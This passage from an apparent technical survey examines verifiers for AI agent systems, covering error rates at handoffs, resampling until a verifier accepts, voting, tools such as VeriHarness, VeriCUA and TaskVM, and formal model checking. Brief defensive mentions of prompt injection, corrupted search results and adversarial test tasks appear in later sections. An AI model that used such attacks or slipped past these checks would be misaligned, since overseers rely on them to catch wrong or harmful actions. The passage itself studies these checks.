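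Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested what agents leave out of their messages. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each held part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. The same model scored 92.5% with 777 tokens when it saw all the evidence. All five agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of questions. A verifier that tests only the claims in a message would miss such omissions. To catch them, it would need a list of what the message should contain, such as the named outputs in VeriMAP's plans.

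An outside verifier is one way in which *PACE* expects communication to help. Wu and colleagues' repair model, in which a change fixes wrong work with probability α and damages correct work with probability β, shows how. If the verifier screens each change, another round raises the share of correct work, *p*, when

(1 − p)α(1 − f) > pβ(1 − d)

In the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, work that was more than 83% likely to be correct was better left unchanged. With a verifier that wrongly blocks 10% of good changes, another round is worthwhile even when the work is 90% likely to be correct, provided the verifier blocks more than half of the damaging changes. *PACE* says this is possible but that its nine studies do not establish it, and recommends giving any verifier to the single agent as well.

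### Checking only some handoffs

VeriMAP checks every subtask, but its planner writes more tests for harder problems, with about 17 per task on BigCodeBench-Hard and 8 on GSM8K. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Anchan and Sen compare checking every handoff with checking only the uncertain or important ones. The closest evidence is about checking actions, and it is mixed. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed more dangerous actions than its first stage alone, while *PolicyGuard*, which checks only proposed changes, raised success on airline tasks.

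In theory, a limited number of checks should go where errors are most likely. Anchan and Sen show that, if a retry is as good as a first attempt, a check removes a loss of roughly *d* times the step's error rate. For the single agent in their illustrative ledger, a check on the 100th transaction removes about 20 times as much loss as a check on the first. If fresh agents take over every five transactions, the error rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.8% before the next handoff, so a transaction's position matters much less when choosing where to check.

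Some results also matter more because later work depends on them. In the ledger experiment, fees were a percentage of the running balance. Late in the team's ledgers, 283 of 340 fees that followed a wrong balance were wrong, compared with 3 of 55 that followed a correct one. Checking the balance would therefore protect more later work than checking a single deposit. The check would have to recompute the balance, because comparing the summary with the agent's last reported figure would find few errors. In the calibration runs, 99 of 100 summaries of the length used in the experiment copied that figure, whether or not it was right.

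Suppose a task has 20 handoffs. Five have an error rate of 6.5% and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, for an average of 2%. With the earlier verifier (d = 0.8, f = 0.03), checking only the five risky handoffs catches 81% of the errors that checking all 20 would catch, with a quarter of the checks and false rejections. As with the easy and hard tasks in the step model, an agent that recovers from 70% of rejections would gain from checking the five and lose from checking the rest.

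These figures hold only if the harness can tell which handoffs are risky. If it chose five at random, it would catch only 25% of the errors it would catch by checking them all. Choosing handoffs by the agent's own confidence would leave unchecked the errors that the agent makes confidently.

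## Choosing among several attempts with an imperfect verifier

A system can use its budget to make several complete attempts at a task and have a verifier choose among them, instead of checking each step or handoff. This suits programs and reports, which an agent can write many times without side effects, but not issuing refunds, unless the agent works on a copy of the database.

Two procedures are common. In the first, the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt or the system reaches a limit. In the second, the agent makes a fixed number of attempts and the system picks one by score or by vote.

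### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose 30% of attempts are correct and the system allows at most three per task. With *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, an attempt has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance of being correct and accepted, and a 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% chance of being wrong but accepted. The verifier rejects the other 66%, so it rejects all three attempts in 0.66³ = 28.7% of tasks. The table compares this verifier with a stricter one.

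| Verifier | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Average attempts with no limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *f* = 0.1, *d* = 0.9 | 56.6% | 14.7% | 28.7% | 2.9 |
| *f* = 0.4, *d* = 0.98 | 44.2% | 3.4% | 52.4% | 5.2 |

The stricter verifier prevents most wrong answers but also loses correct ones, because three attempts are often too few to produce a correct answer that it accepts. If compute is ignored, it is the better choice under the earlier rule for weighing harm against value when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the value of a correct one.

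With nine or more attempts, the stricter verifier instead yields more correct answers, as well as fewer wrong ones. With no limit on attempts, both systems eventually accept an answer for every task, and those answers are correct 92.8% of the time with the stricter verifier, compared with 79.4% with the other. A false-rejection rate that is too high when only a few attempts are allowed can therefore be acceptable when the limit is raised.

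### Why more attempts don't make accepted answers more accurate

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct. The system reaches attempt *k* only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones. That condition reduces the chance of accepting a correct answer and the chance of accepting a wrong one by the same factor, which cancels out. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

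p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more sampling gives more tasks an answer but doesn't change the proportion of answers that are wrong. Only a better agent or a better verifier can reduce that proportion, and detecting wrong answers usually matters most. In the example, raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.98 while keeping *f* at 0.1 increases accuracy from 79% to 95%, whereas removing all false rejections instead increases it only to 81%.

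Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model can't catch up with any amount of sampling. They tested this on short programming tasks, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed, and several couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget.

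The results were worse than the formula predicts, because accepted answers became less accurate as the number of attempts grew. The formula assumes every task is equally hard. In practice, the agent solves the easy tasks early, and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

The formal model includes rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Llama succeeds in 87% of its attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of all tasks, and in 13% of its attempts on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of wrong ones. These rates give the following results.

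| Attempt | Hard tasks among those remaining | Correct answers added | Wrong answers added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if the third is free. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. The best limit was much higher for some models when wrong programs did less harm.

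The study can't show what false rejections would do, because Stroebl and colleagues excluded tasks where the original tests had rejected correct programs. Its models are also old, but the argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on the model, and later work mostly refines it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lets the agent's success rate and the verifier's error rates vary between tasks, and shows that false acceptances lower the rate of correct answers by at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average false-acceptance rate, 1 − *d*. The system therefore performs almost as if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer when there are few attempts, and reaches the ceiling when there are many. In the example with the stricter verifier, false acceptances reduce correct answers only from 44.9% to 44.2%, so nearly all the loss comes from false rejections and the limit of three attempts.

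Besides avoiding harm, giving up early on hard tasks and moving the remaining attempts to solvable ones saves tokens. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that wrong attempts were longer than correct ones in every workload it tested, and that tasks with lower success rates produced longer outputs.

Another option is to improve the tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. In one case, it exposed a faulty program that had passed the benchmark's own tests. A better test raises *d* and therefore the ceiling, which another attempt does not.

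### Choosing from a fixed number of attempts

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, making three attempts in parallel and picking an accepted one at random gives the same 56.6% success rate as making them one at a time and stopping at the first acceptance. The parallel approach always uses three attempts, compared with an average of 2.1 when stopping early, but it can finish sooner and also lets the system compare the attempts.

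Majority voting chooses among attempts without a verifier. It works only if the correct answer is the most common one, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. With ten independent attempts at 30% accuracy, there is a 97% chance that at least one is correct. The correct answer will usually win the vote if the wrong attempts all give different answers, but it will usually lose if they all give the same one. More attempts increase the chance that at least one is correct, but when the wrong attempts agree, they also make the correct answer more likely to lose the vote.

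A verifier can find a correct answer that only one attempt gives, but its tokens could have paid for more attempts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off. Their verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring a solution, and it can check each solution several times. With *S* solutions and *V* checks of each, total compute is proportional to

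S(1 + λV)

where *λ* is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained verifier has *λ* = 2, so one solution with 32 checks uses as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

At an equal number of solutions, the verifier looked much better than voting. With Llama 3.1 8B on school competition mathematics, it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. But once Singhi and colleagues counted the compute for checking, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better, a gain of at most about five of the 128 test problems. Voting also needed less compute with QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, though there the verifier needed only four times as much to match it.

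The verifier was most useful on hard problems and with large budgets, where voting had stopped improving. Even then, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks on each one. In the fitted curves, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. With ten times the budget, a system should make about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

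These ratios hold only when checks are long. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares verifiers that write out their reasoning with scorers, which only output a score, and finds scorers more practical at realistic budgets. A scorer writes almost nothing, so *λ* is close to zero and scoring every solution takes little from the budget for solving.

### VeriHarness: checking where attempts agree and disagree

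Voting is simple for a mathematics answer but harder for reports, because two good reports rarely match word for word. Each report also contains many claims, and the best one overall may have errors that another avoids. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system for this kind of work. It takes ten attempts by one model and uses the same model to check them against the source files, without access to reference answers.

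In the paper's illustration, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts use a draft and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. A "disagreement resolver" examines claims on which the attempts differ. It finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is the correct figure, although voting would have chosen 100 million. Separately, a "consensus challenger" tests claims that all the attempts share, looks for requirements they all missed, and finds that the currency should be euros. The model then starts with a fresh context, reads both sets of findings, chooses the attempt with the fewest proven defects and corrects it. The result is 120 million euros, which none of the attempts gave.

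Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks:

- APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting.
- Workspace-Bench Lite has 100 tasks that depend on large collections of files.
- WorkBuddy Bench has 200 coding, office and web tasks.
- SpreadsheetBench 2 covers business spreadsheets.
- JobBench has 65 tasks from 35 office occupations.

The table gives the average score over the five. In a tournament, the model compares attempts in pairs and advances the winner. The plain verifier has the same files and tools as VeriHarness but not its procedure or its library of checking instructions.

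| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One call that scores all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Plain verifier, selection only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Plain verifier with revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
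| Best attempt according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness scored highest on every benchmark with both models, but it achieved only about 30% of the improvement that a perfect choice among the ten attempts would have brought. The reported variation comes from repeating the verification three times on the same attempts, so it does not include variation between different sets of ten attempts.

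Most of the lead over the plain verifier seems to come from the library, which lists common failures and how to test for them. Without the library, VeriHarness scored 51.3 with Flash and 53.8 with Opus, less than a point above the plain verifier with revision. The library's writers drew on failures in development tasks, some of which may be included in the main results. But when Opus wrote its own library from its failures, it also scored higher on tasks it had not learned from than it did with an empty library, by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2.

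Selection cost $1.44 per task with Flash, less than the tournament. With Opus, it cost $3.92, about a quarter of the tournament's cost and half the estimated cost of voting. Voting is expensive here because a model has to read ten long attempts to decide which is most typical. VeriHarness benefits from discounts on text that the model has recently processed. At full price, selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus. Revision costs about three times as much as selection.

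These figures exclude the cost of generating the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for every ten, which is more than ten times the average cost of selection. The comparison with voting and tournaments is fair because every method chose from the same ten attempts, but the comparison with a single attempt does not hold compute equal. A more useful test for someone with a small budget would be to have the same verifier check and revise one attempt.

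### Why shared errors survive

Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims in Opus's attempts at APEX-Agents tasks. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those were wrong. So all ten made the same error or omission on about 18% of the claims. If attempts failed independently, all ten would be wrong only about once in 1,000 cases, even if each were wrong half the time.

The attempts share a model and a set of files, so they can all rely on the same draft or misread the same heading. Neither voting nor choosing a different attempt removes an error they all share. Selection raised the score by only 0.6 points on tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed. At least one version was correct for 74% of disputed claims, but the most common version was right only 47% of the time.

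Shared errors also lower the success rate in the earlier example. Suppose every attempt fails on 40% of tasks and half of the attempts succeed on the other tasks, so 30% of attempts are still correct overall. With the first verifier and three attempts, the system now delivers a correct answer in 47% of tasks instead of 57%. More attempts cannot raise that above 54%.

The challenger is meant to catch shared errors, but it uses the same model and tends to look in the same places. In about 70% of the shared errors that it examined but did not reject, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. It never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, so its weakness on shared claims was in detecting errors. The libraries that Opus wrote for two of the benchmarks both eventually included a warning that getting the same number again does not confirm it.

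Using different models for the attempts may help if the models fail on different tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the gain from dividing attempts between two models shrinks or stays the same as their chances of success become more correlated.

### When one judgement is worth many calls

A verifier that only rereads an attempt misses whatever the attempt left out. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that collects its own evidence to check agents that operate phones and computers. After the agent finishes, the verifier inspects the device, writes a list of requirements and chooses what to look at next, such as a screen, a file or a database. It doesn't count the agent's claim to have finished as evidence that a requirement was met. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains.

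In one run, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run: a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and a verifier that wrote a checking program without first inspecting the device. VeriCUA, however, found the extra clips in the phone's media store. The table treats abstentions as rejections.

| Environment | Verifier | Wrong runs accepted | Correct runs rejected | Accepted runs that were correct |
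|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 79.3% |
| | Checking program | 16.9% | 15.2% | 77.8% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 90.6% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 68.2% |
| | Checking program | 25.9% | 21.9% | 70.6% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 80.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
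| | Checking program | 21.7% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 77.4% |

If every task is equally hard, the last column is also the upper limit for sampling until acceptance. On ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeds in 23.7% of runs, three attempts with the checking program would deliver a correct result in 36% of tasks and a wrong one in 35%. With VeriCUA, 35% of tasks would get a correct result and 10% a wrong one. The extra calls would prevent most wrong results while losing almost no correct ones.

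Those calls are worthwhile because they find new evidence. In the phone tests, VeriCUA rejected 42% of correct runs when it could only look at the screen. When it could also read files and databases, it rejected 12% and still accepted only three wrong runs. In a separate test on recordings, running a simple judge ten times instead of once raised its accuracy on hard cases only from 57.4% to 58.5%, while VeriCUA scored 68.7% with a restricted budget. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that, of the methods tested, a verifier that operates the software itself gained the most from repeated checks. This is probably because the verifier could take a different route each time.

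When VeriCUA works from recordings, however, it can't open files that they don't show, and its advantage depends on how hard the case is. Sun and colleagues used OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labeled recordings, 284 of which form a hard subset.

| Verifier | Hard subset | All recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, one call | 57.0% | 87.0% |
| VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% | 87.2% |
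| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 69.7% | 89.7% |

VeriCUA was much better than a single call to the same model on hard recordings, but the overall scores imply that it was worse on the rest, at about 94% compared with 99%. This contrast may be exaggerated if recordings were included in the hard subset because simple judges failed on them. A single call to a stronger model did almost as well as VeriCUA on the hard recordings and better overall.

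In the phone tests, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the checking program. On OSReward it used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per recording, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. For recordings, a designer would do better to start with one call and save the longer investigation for cases that call can't settle. The longer check is easier to justify for a live system, particularly when a false success would enter the training data and a delay of a minute or two doesn't matter.

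## Formal checks and how their cost grows with the number of agents

Before any agent starts, a formal method called model checking examines every run the system could produce. A verifier that inspects a finished run, by contrast, can find errors only in that run. To use model checking, the designer lists the states the system can be in and the possible moves between them, and writes a rule the states must satisfy. A program then follows every move from the starting state and looks for a state that breaks the rule.

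### Two agents and one file

Suppose two agents edit the same file and must never write at the same time. Each agent is idle, ready or writing. An idle agent looks at the file and becomes ready if the other agent isn't writing. A ready agent can start writing, and a writing agent can finish and become idle.

The two agents have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The program finds that they can reach all nine, including the one in which both write. It also reports the steps that lead to that state: the first agent looks, the second agent looks, the first writes, and the second writes. Both agents follow their instructions in this sequence, but hundreds of ordinary test runs might never produce it.

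The usual fix is a lock, which the harness gives to one agent at a time. An idle agent must get the lock before it becomes ready, and it returns the lock when it finishes writing. The agents can now reach only five states: both idle, or either agent ready or writing while the other is idle. They never both write, so the rule holds for every order of moves and for runs of any length. It also holds whatever the language models propose, because the harness controls the lock.

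The guarantee covers a model of the system, which may differ from the real one. If one agent can also change the file through a command line that ignores the lock, the proof is still valid but the file isn't protected. The proof also doesn't cover what the agents write, or whether they ever get to write. An agent that takes the lock and never releases it obeys the rule but blocks the other agent forever.

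The rule may also be wrong. Designers often write rules in ordinary language and have a language model translate them into formal notation. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o described planning problems in a formal language. Its notation was valid 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the descriptions had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a mistranslation is hard to notice because the checker gives the same "no violation found" result for the wrong rule as for the right one.

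### How the number of states grows

If *k* agents have *m* states each, they have up to mᵏ joint states. For the shared file, *m* is 3.

| Agents | Reachable states without the lock | Reachable states with the lock |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 41 |

Realistic agents have many more than three states. A model might need to record whether an agent has logged in, seen personal data or exceeded its budget. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten facts give 1,024 states per agent, and three such agents have up to about a billion joint states. Model-checking programs can often store many states compactly or skip orderings of the agents' actions that don't affect the result, but this doesn't always prevent the growth.

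According to Dantas and colleagues, the number of states also grows exponentially with the length of the plan. This can happen when the agent can choose between actions at each step. With ten possible actions per step, there are 10³⁰ possible 30-step plans, although many of them may lead to the same states. If the plan is already fixed, there is only one sequence to check, and the work grows roughly in proportion to its length.

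With the standard method for checking rules about the order of events, the work can also grow exponentially with the length of the rule. If each extra condition doubled the work, ten more would multiply it by about 1,000. But many useful rules are short, such as "no data access before login", so the number of states is often the bigger problem.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues compares several methods. AgentSpec tests each action against the rules just before the action runs. AgentProof checks a workflow that the designer drew up in advance as a graph of connected steps.

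| Method | How the work grows | Largest reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Test each action (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Milliseconds per rule, one agent |
| Model-check one agent's plan | With the number of states, and exponentially with rule length | 5 to 30 actions |
| Check a fixed workflow (AgentProof) | With workflow size times rule size | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
| Model-check several agents as a concurrent system | Exponentially in the worst case, with known methods | None in the survey |

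Researchers have tested 5 to 30 actions. The limit may be higher, but a software task can take hundreds. AgentProof handles far larger structures because the workflow is fixed, but it can't check a plan that an agent makes up as it goes along. Across 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55%.

It is harder to check whether some agents could together force a bad outcome, whatever the others do. Dantas and colleagues cite a proof that the work is manageable relative to the size of the model when every agent can see everything. But the model may already have mᵏ states, so the work can still be large. When agents can't see each other's states but remember their entire history, no program can answer the question correctly in every case. The survey treats this as the realistic case because language models can't see each other's reasoning.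 However, the impossibility proof assumes unlimited memory, which an agent with a limited context doesn't have.

Only two of the 38 studies in the survey verify systems with several agents, and Dantas and colleagues find that both reduce the agents to a single sequence of steps. One combines the tasks of several factory robots into one diagram of states and moves. The other, AgentVerify, puts the language model inside such a diagram as a component that could output anything. Reducing the agents to a single sequence can hide the error in the file example. If the diagram has the first agent look and write before the second agent looks, the dangerous order never occurs and the checker finds no error.

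A single diagram doesn't have to leave anything out, though. The nine-state example is one, and it reveals the error because it includes the agents' moves in every order. So the criticism matters only to the extent that the two studies left out orders that could occur in practice.

### Can one language model check another's answer?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that there are some answers no language model can check. A model does roughly N²·d calculations to process an input of *N* tokens, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. The total doesn't depend on how hard the question is. One small Llama model used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation.

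They argue that a model can't correctly do a task that needs more calculations than that. A second agent has the same limit, so it can't check the first agent's answer either. Their example is a claim to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing the route with every alternative would mean examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

The argument is strongest for a verifier that reads an answer and outputs only a score, because it gets a single round of computation. An agent that reasons in writing gets another round for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each round has the same limit, but a long calculation can consist of many small steps, as it does in any computer. Their better objection is that token budgets are too small for the hardest problems. They describe their view of reasoning models as intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for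 later.

Their theorem is also too strong. Under it, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task that takes n³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. But if *n* is close to *N*, n³ exceeds N²·d only when *n* is larger than *d*, which is typically in the thousands. For smaller *n*, the total number of calculations doesn't rule out a correct answer.

Checking can also take much less work than solving. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s tests a claimed result by multiplying the matrices by a random list of numbers, which takes about 3 million. A wrong result passes each test with a probability of at most one half, so 20 tests, or about 60 million multiplications, reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million.

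How hard a route is to verify depends on what the verifier has to establish. To test whether a route visits all 20 cities and is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, it only has to check that each city is included and add up 20 distances. Proving that no shorter route exists is much harder, but the figure of 6 × 10¹⁶ assumes that the verifier uses no shortcuts, as Sikka and Sikka acknowledge. A standard algorithm needs about 400 million steps for 20 cities. Researchers have proved that particular routes through tens of thousands of cities are the shortest possible, although they still cannot do this for the worst cases.

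An agent can run such an algorithm as a program instead of working through it in text. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems, and several language models working together, can do more than one model alone. But a model checker still has to handle the growth in joint states, whichever agent calls it.

### TaskVM: fixing the form of the task

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that makes an agent's work easier to check by giving each task a fixed form. The user specifies which values should change and which must stay the same. If the task is to postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. An agent makes the changes by clicking and typing in ordinary applications. A separate verifier then compares new screenshots with the specification before the system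 marks the task complete.

TaskVM's verifier is a language model, so it doesn't prove anything about all possible runs. Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with an agent that controlled the screen directly and one that wrote a plan first. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 36 tasks. A task passed only if it met every test that applied to it.

| Design | Tasks passed | Average share of tests met | Model calls | Total time |
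|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87.0% | 1,126 | 19,960 seconds |
| Direct control | 18 of 36 | 76.1% | 1,361 | 9,010 seconds |
| Plan first | 17 of 36 | 73.7% | 1,031 | 6,695 seconds |

TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as direct control but made 17% fewer model calls. For each task passed, it used 950 seconds and 54 calls, compared with 501 seconds and 76 calls for direct control. The number of calls alone doesn't show which design used more computation.

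Yang and colleagues warn that verification explains only part of the delay. TaskVM also has to turn the screen into a list of values, keep its own interface up to date and carry out actions in controlled stages. The researchers didn't measure TaskVM without the verifier, so the share of the delay that comes from checking is unknown.

The gain in success is also uncertain. Three extra tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −15 to +31 percentage points if the two sets of runs are independent. Yang and colleagues also derived the tasks from TaskVM's own design, and some tests covered functions that the other two designs lacked, such as a command to restore an earlier state. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that tested this, and the other two designs did so in none of 8.

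Such a specification should catch some of the other agents' errors. The direct agent often stopped before an application had saved its changes, and the planning agent altered neighbouring fields in forms. But a screenshot shows only what is on the screen. A booking page may display the new date even though the airline's system hasn't processed the refund.

In a separate set of 18 harder tasks, TaskVM failed one because of a timing conflict between a signing window and the click that confirmed an undo. A model checker could find that kind of error in advance if the designer included both events in the model.

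### Designing tasks that are easy to check

The lock in the file example makes the system safe and much easier to check. With 20 agents, it cuts the number of reachable states from 3.5 billion to 41 by making the agents take turns. But if all 20 need the file at once for 30 seconds each, the last one waits nine and a half minutes.

Dividing the work can make formal checks faster. Suppose ten pairs of agents each share a separate file, and each pair can be in five states. Together, the pairs have almost 10 million joint states (5¹⁰), but a checker that examines each pair separately needs to check only 50. This works as long as the pairs don't affect each other and no rule involves more than one file.

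A shared budget is a rule that involves every agent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000, neither of which can see what the other is doing. If one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A central component that sees the whole state tests each proposal against a fixed list of rules and records every decision. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even after a prompt injection. The checking work grows with the number of proposals and rules, and it doesn't require exploring the agents' joint states. The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones or that the agents ever finish. Sterling applies the design to healthcare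 billing and the disclosure of security flaws, where the rules are explicit and auditors need a complete record.

Asking for an answer that meets set requirements, rather than the best possible answer, can also make checking easier. A verifier can quickly confirm that a flight leaves on Thursday and costs less than $300, but it would have to search every airline to confirm that no cheaper flight exists. With the easier check, the passenger is less certain of getting the best price.

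All these designs limit what agents can do. TaskVM suits work made up of separate values, such as dates and recipients, but Yang and colleagues say that video editing, 3D modelling and freehand illustration don't fit its format. An agent may also need a legitimate action that the designer didn't foresee. If the harness can't express that action, it never reaches the verifier, so the false-rejection rate *f* doesn't include the lost task.

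Dantas and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system formally checks only the dangerous steps of a long plan, such as logging in, deleting files or making payments, and the agent stays free to choose the others. The system must first recognize which steps are dangerous. They propose tagging risky types of action automatically, but found no study that had tried this within a formal framework such as AgentVerify's.

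## How to test whether checking itself changes success and cost

Yang and colleagues never ran TaskVM without its verifier, so their results can't show what checking contributed. Many other systems have the same problem, because their designers added a verifier together with a planner, extra retries or a stronger model. An experiment can separate these causes if the versions of the system it compares differ in one respect at a time.

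### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter first writes down the task goal and the harm the check should prevent, in terms that someone can test afterwards. For the airline, the goal might be the right booking for the passenger, and the harm any booking change that breaks a stated rule.

Next, the experimenter varies one part of verification strength, such as the threshold, and keeps everything else fixed. In the retail tests by Zhang, Xu and Chen, adding only a verifier reduced the rate of false successes (wrong results that the system accepts) by 48.4 percentage points. A bundle that also included planning, memory and repair reduced it by 49.8 points but added twelve times as much cost. Testing only the bundle would not have shown how little the other parts contributed to the reduction.

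The agents must also stay the same, because a check can help one model and hurt another. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents answered questions using search results, some of them corrupted. A verifier fetched two results for each query and accepted one only if the two overlapped enough. When half the results were corrupted, the verifier raised a Qwen model's score by 3.6 points and lowered a Llama model's by 3.3.

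Each arm should include both harmless and adversarial tasks. Some harmless tasks should be unusual requests, like those in the chemistry laboratory, because a strict verifier is most likely to reject these by mistake. For the adversarial tasks, the experimenter should state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In Mao and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker knew the task and the harness's public behaviour but not its internals.

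Every run should count in its assigned arm. If a slow verifier makes some tasks time out, excluding those tasks removes part of the effect being tested.

### The comparison arms

| Arm | What the harness does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Accepts every step | The starting point for the other arms |
| Log only | Runs the verifier but accepts every step | Against no check: the computation and delay of checking |
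| Random rejection | Rejects steps at random, as often as the real verifier | Against log only: the effect of interruptions and retries |
| Real verifier, at several thresholds | Follows the verifier's verdicts | Against random rejection: the value of the verifier's judgement |
| Near-perfect verifier | Rejects steps according to an answer key | Against the real verifier: the loss from wrong verdicts |
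| No check, same compute | Lets the agent use the tokens that checking would take | Against the real verifier: whether checking is the best use of those tokens |

The log-only arm should succeed about as often as the unchecked one, unless the delay causes failures. A large gap suggests noise or a fault in the harness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, which are known effects that a test should detect.

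If the verifier scores each step, the log-only arm also provides *d* and *f* at every possible threshold. It can predict task success at those thresholds only if the verifier runs after the agent has finished, because an earlier rejection changes what the agent does next. In Zhang, Xu and Chen's retail tests, the false-success rate was 58.3% without a verifier and 21.0% with one. Without the verifier's rejections, the rate in the checked runs would have been 57.2%, so the rejections account for 36.2 points of the 37.3-point gap.

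The test needs a control condition that rejects steps at random, because a retry can help even when the objection is baseless. The harness should reject each type of step at the same rate as the real verifier, since interrupting a lookup differs from interrupting a refund. The verifier should still run so that computation stays similar, and the agent should receive an explanation about as long as a real one but with no information about the error.

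*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a control of this kind for program repair. The study covered 290 pairs of a programming task and a small model on which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each arm then had four more attempts.

| What the model saw | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---:|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice laid out like test results | 11 |
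| Its failed program and the real test results | 26 |
| Only the original task | 26 |

Models given test results solved more tasks than those given generic advice, which suggests that the content of the results helped. But models that started again from the original task solved just as many, so without that comparison the feedback would have looked much more useful than it was. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may use feedback better. Each arm had the same number of attempts, but the models read more tokens in some arms because prompts containing code were about three times as long.

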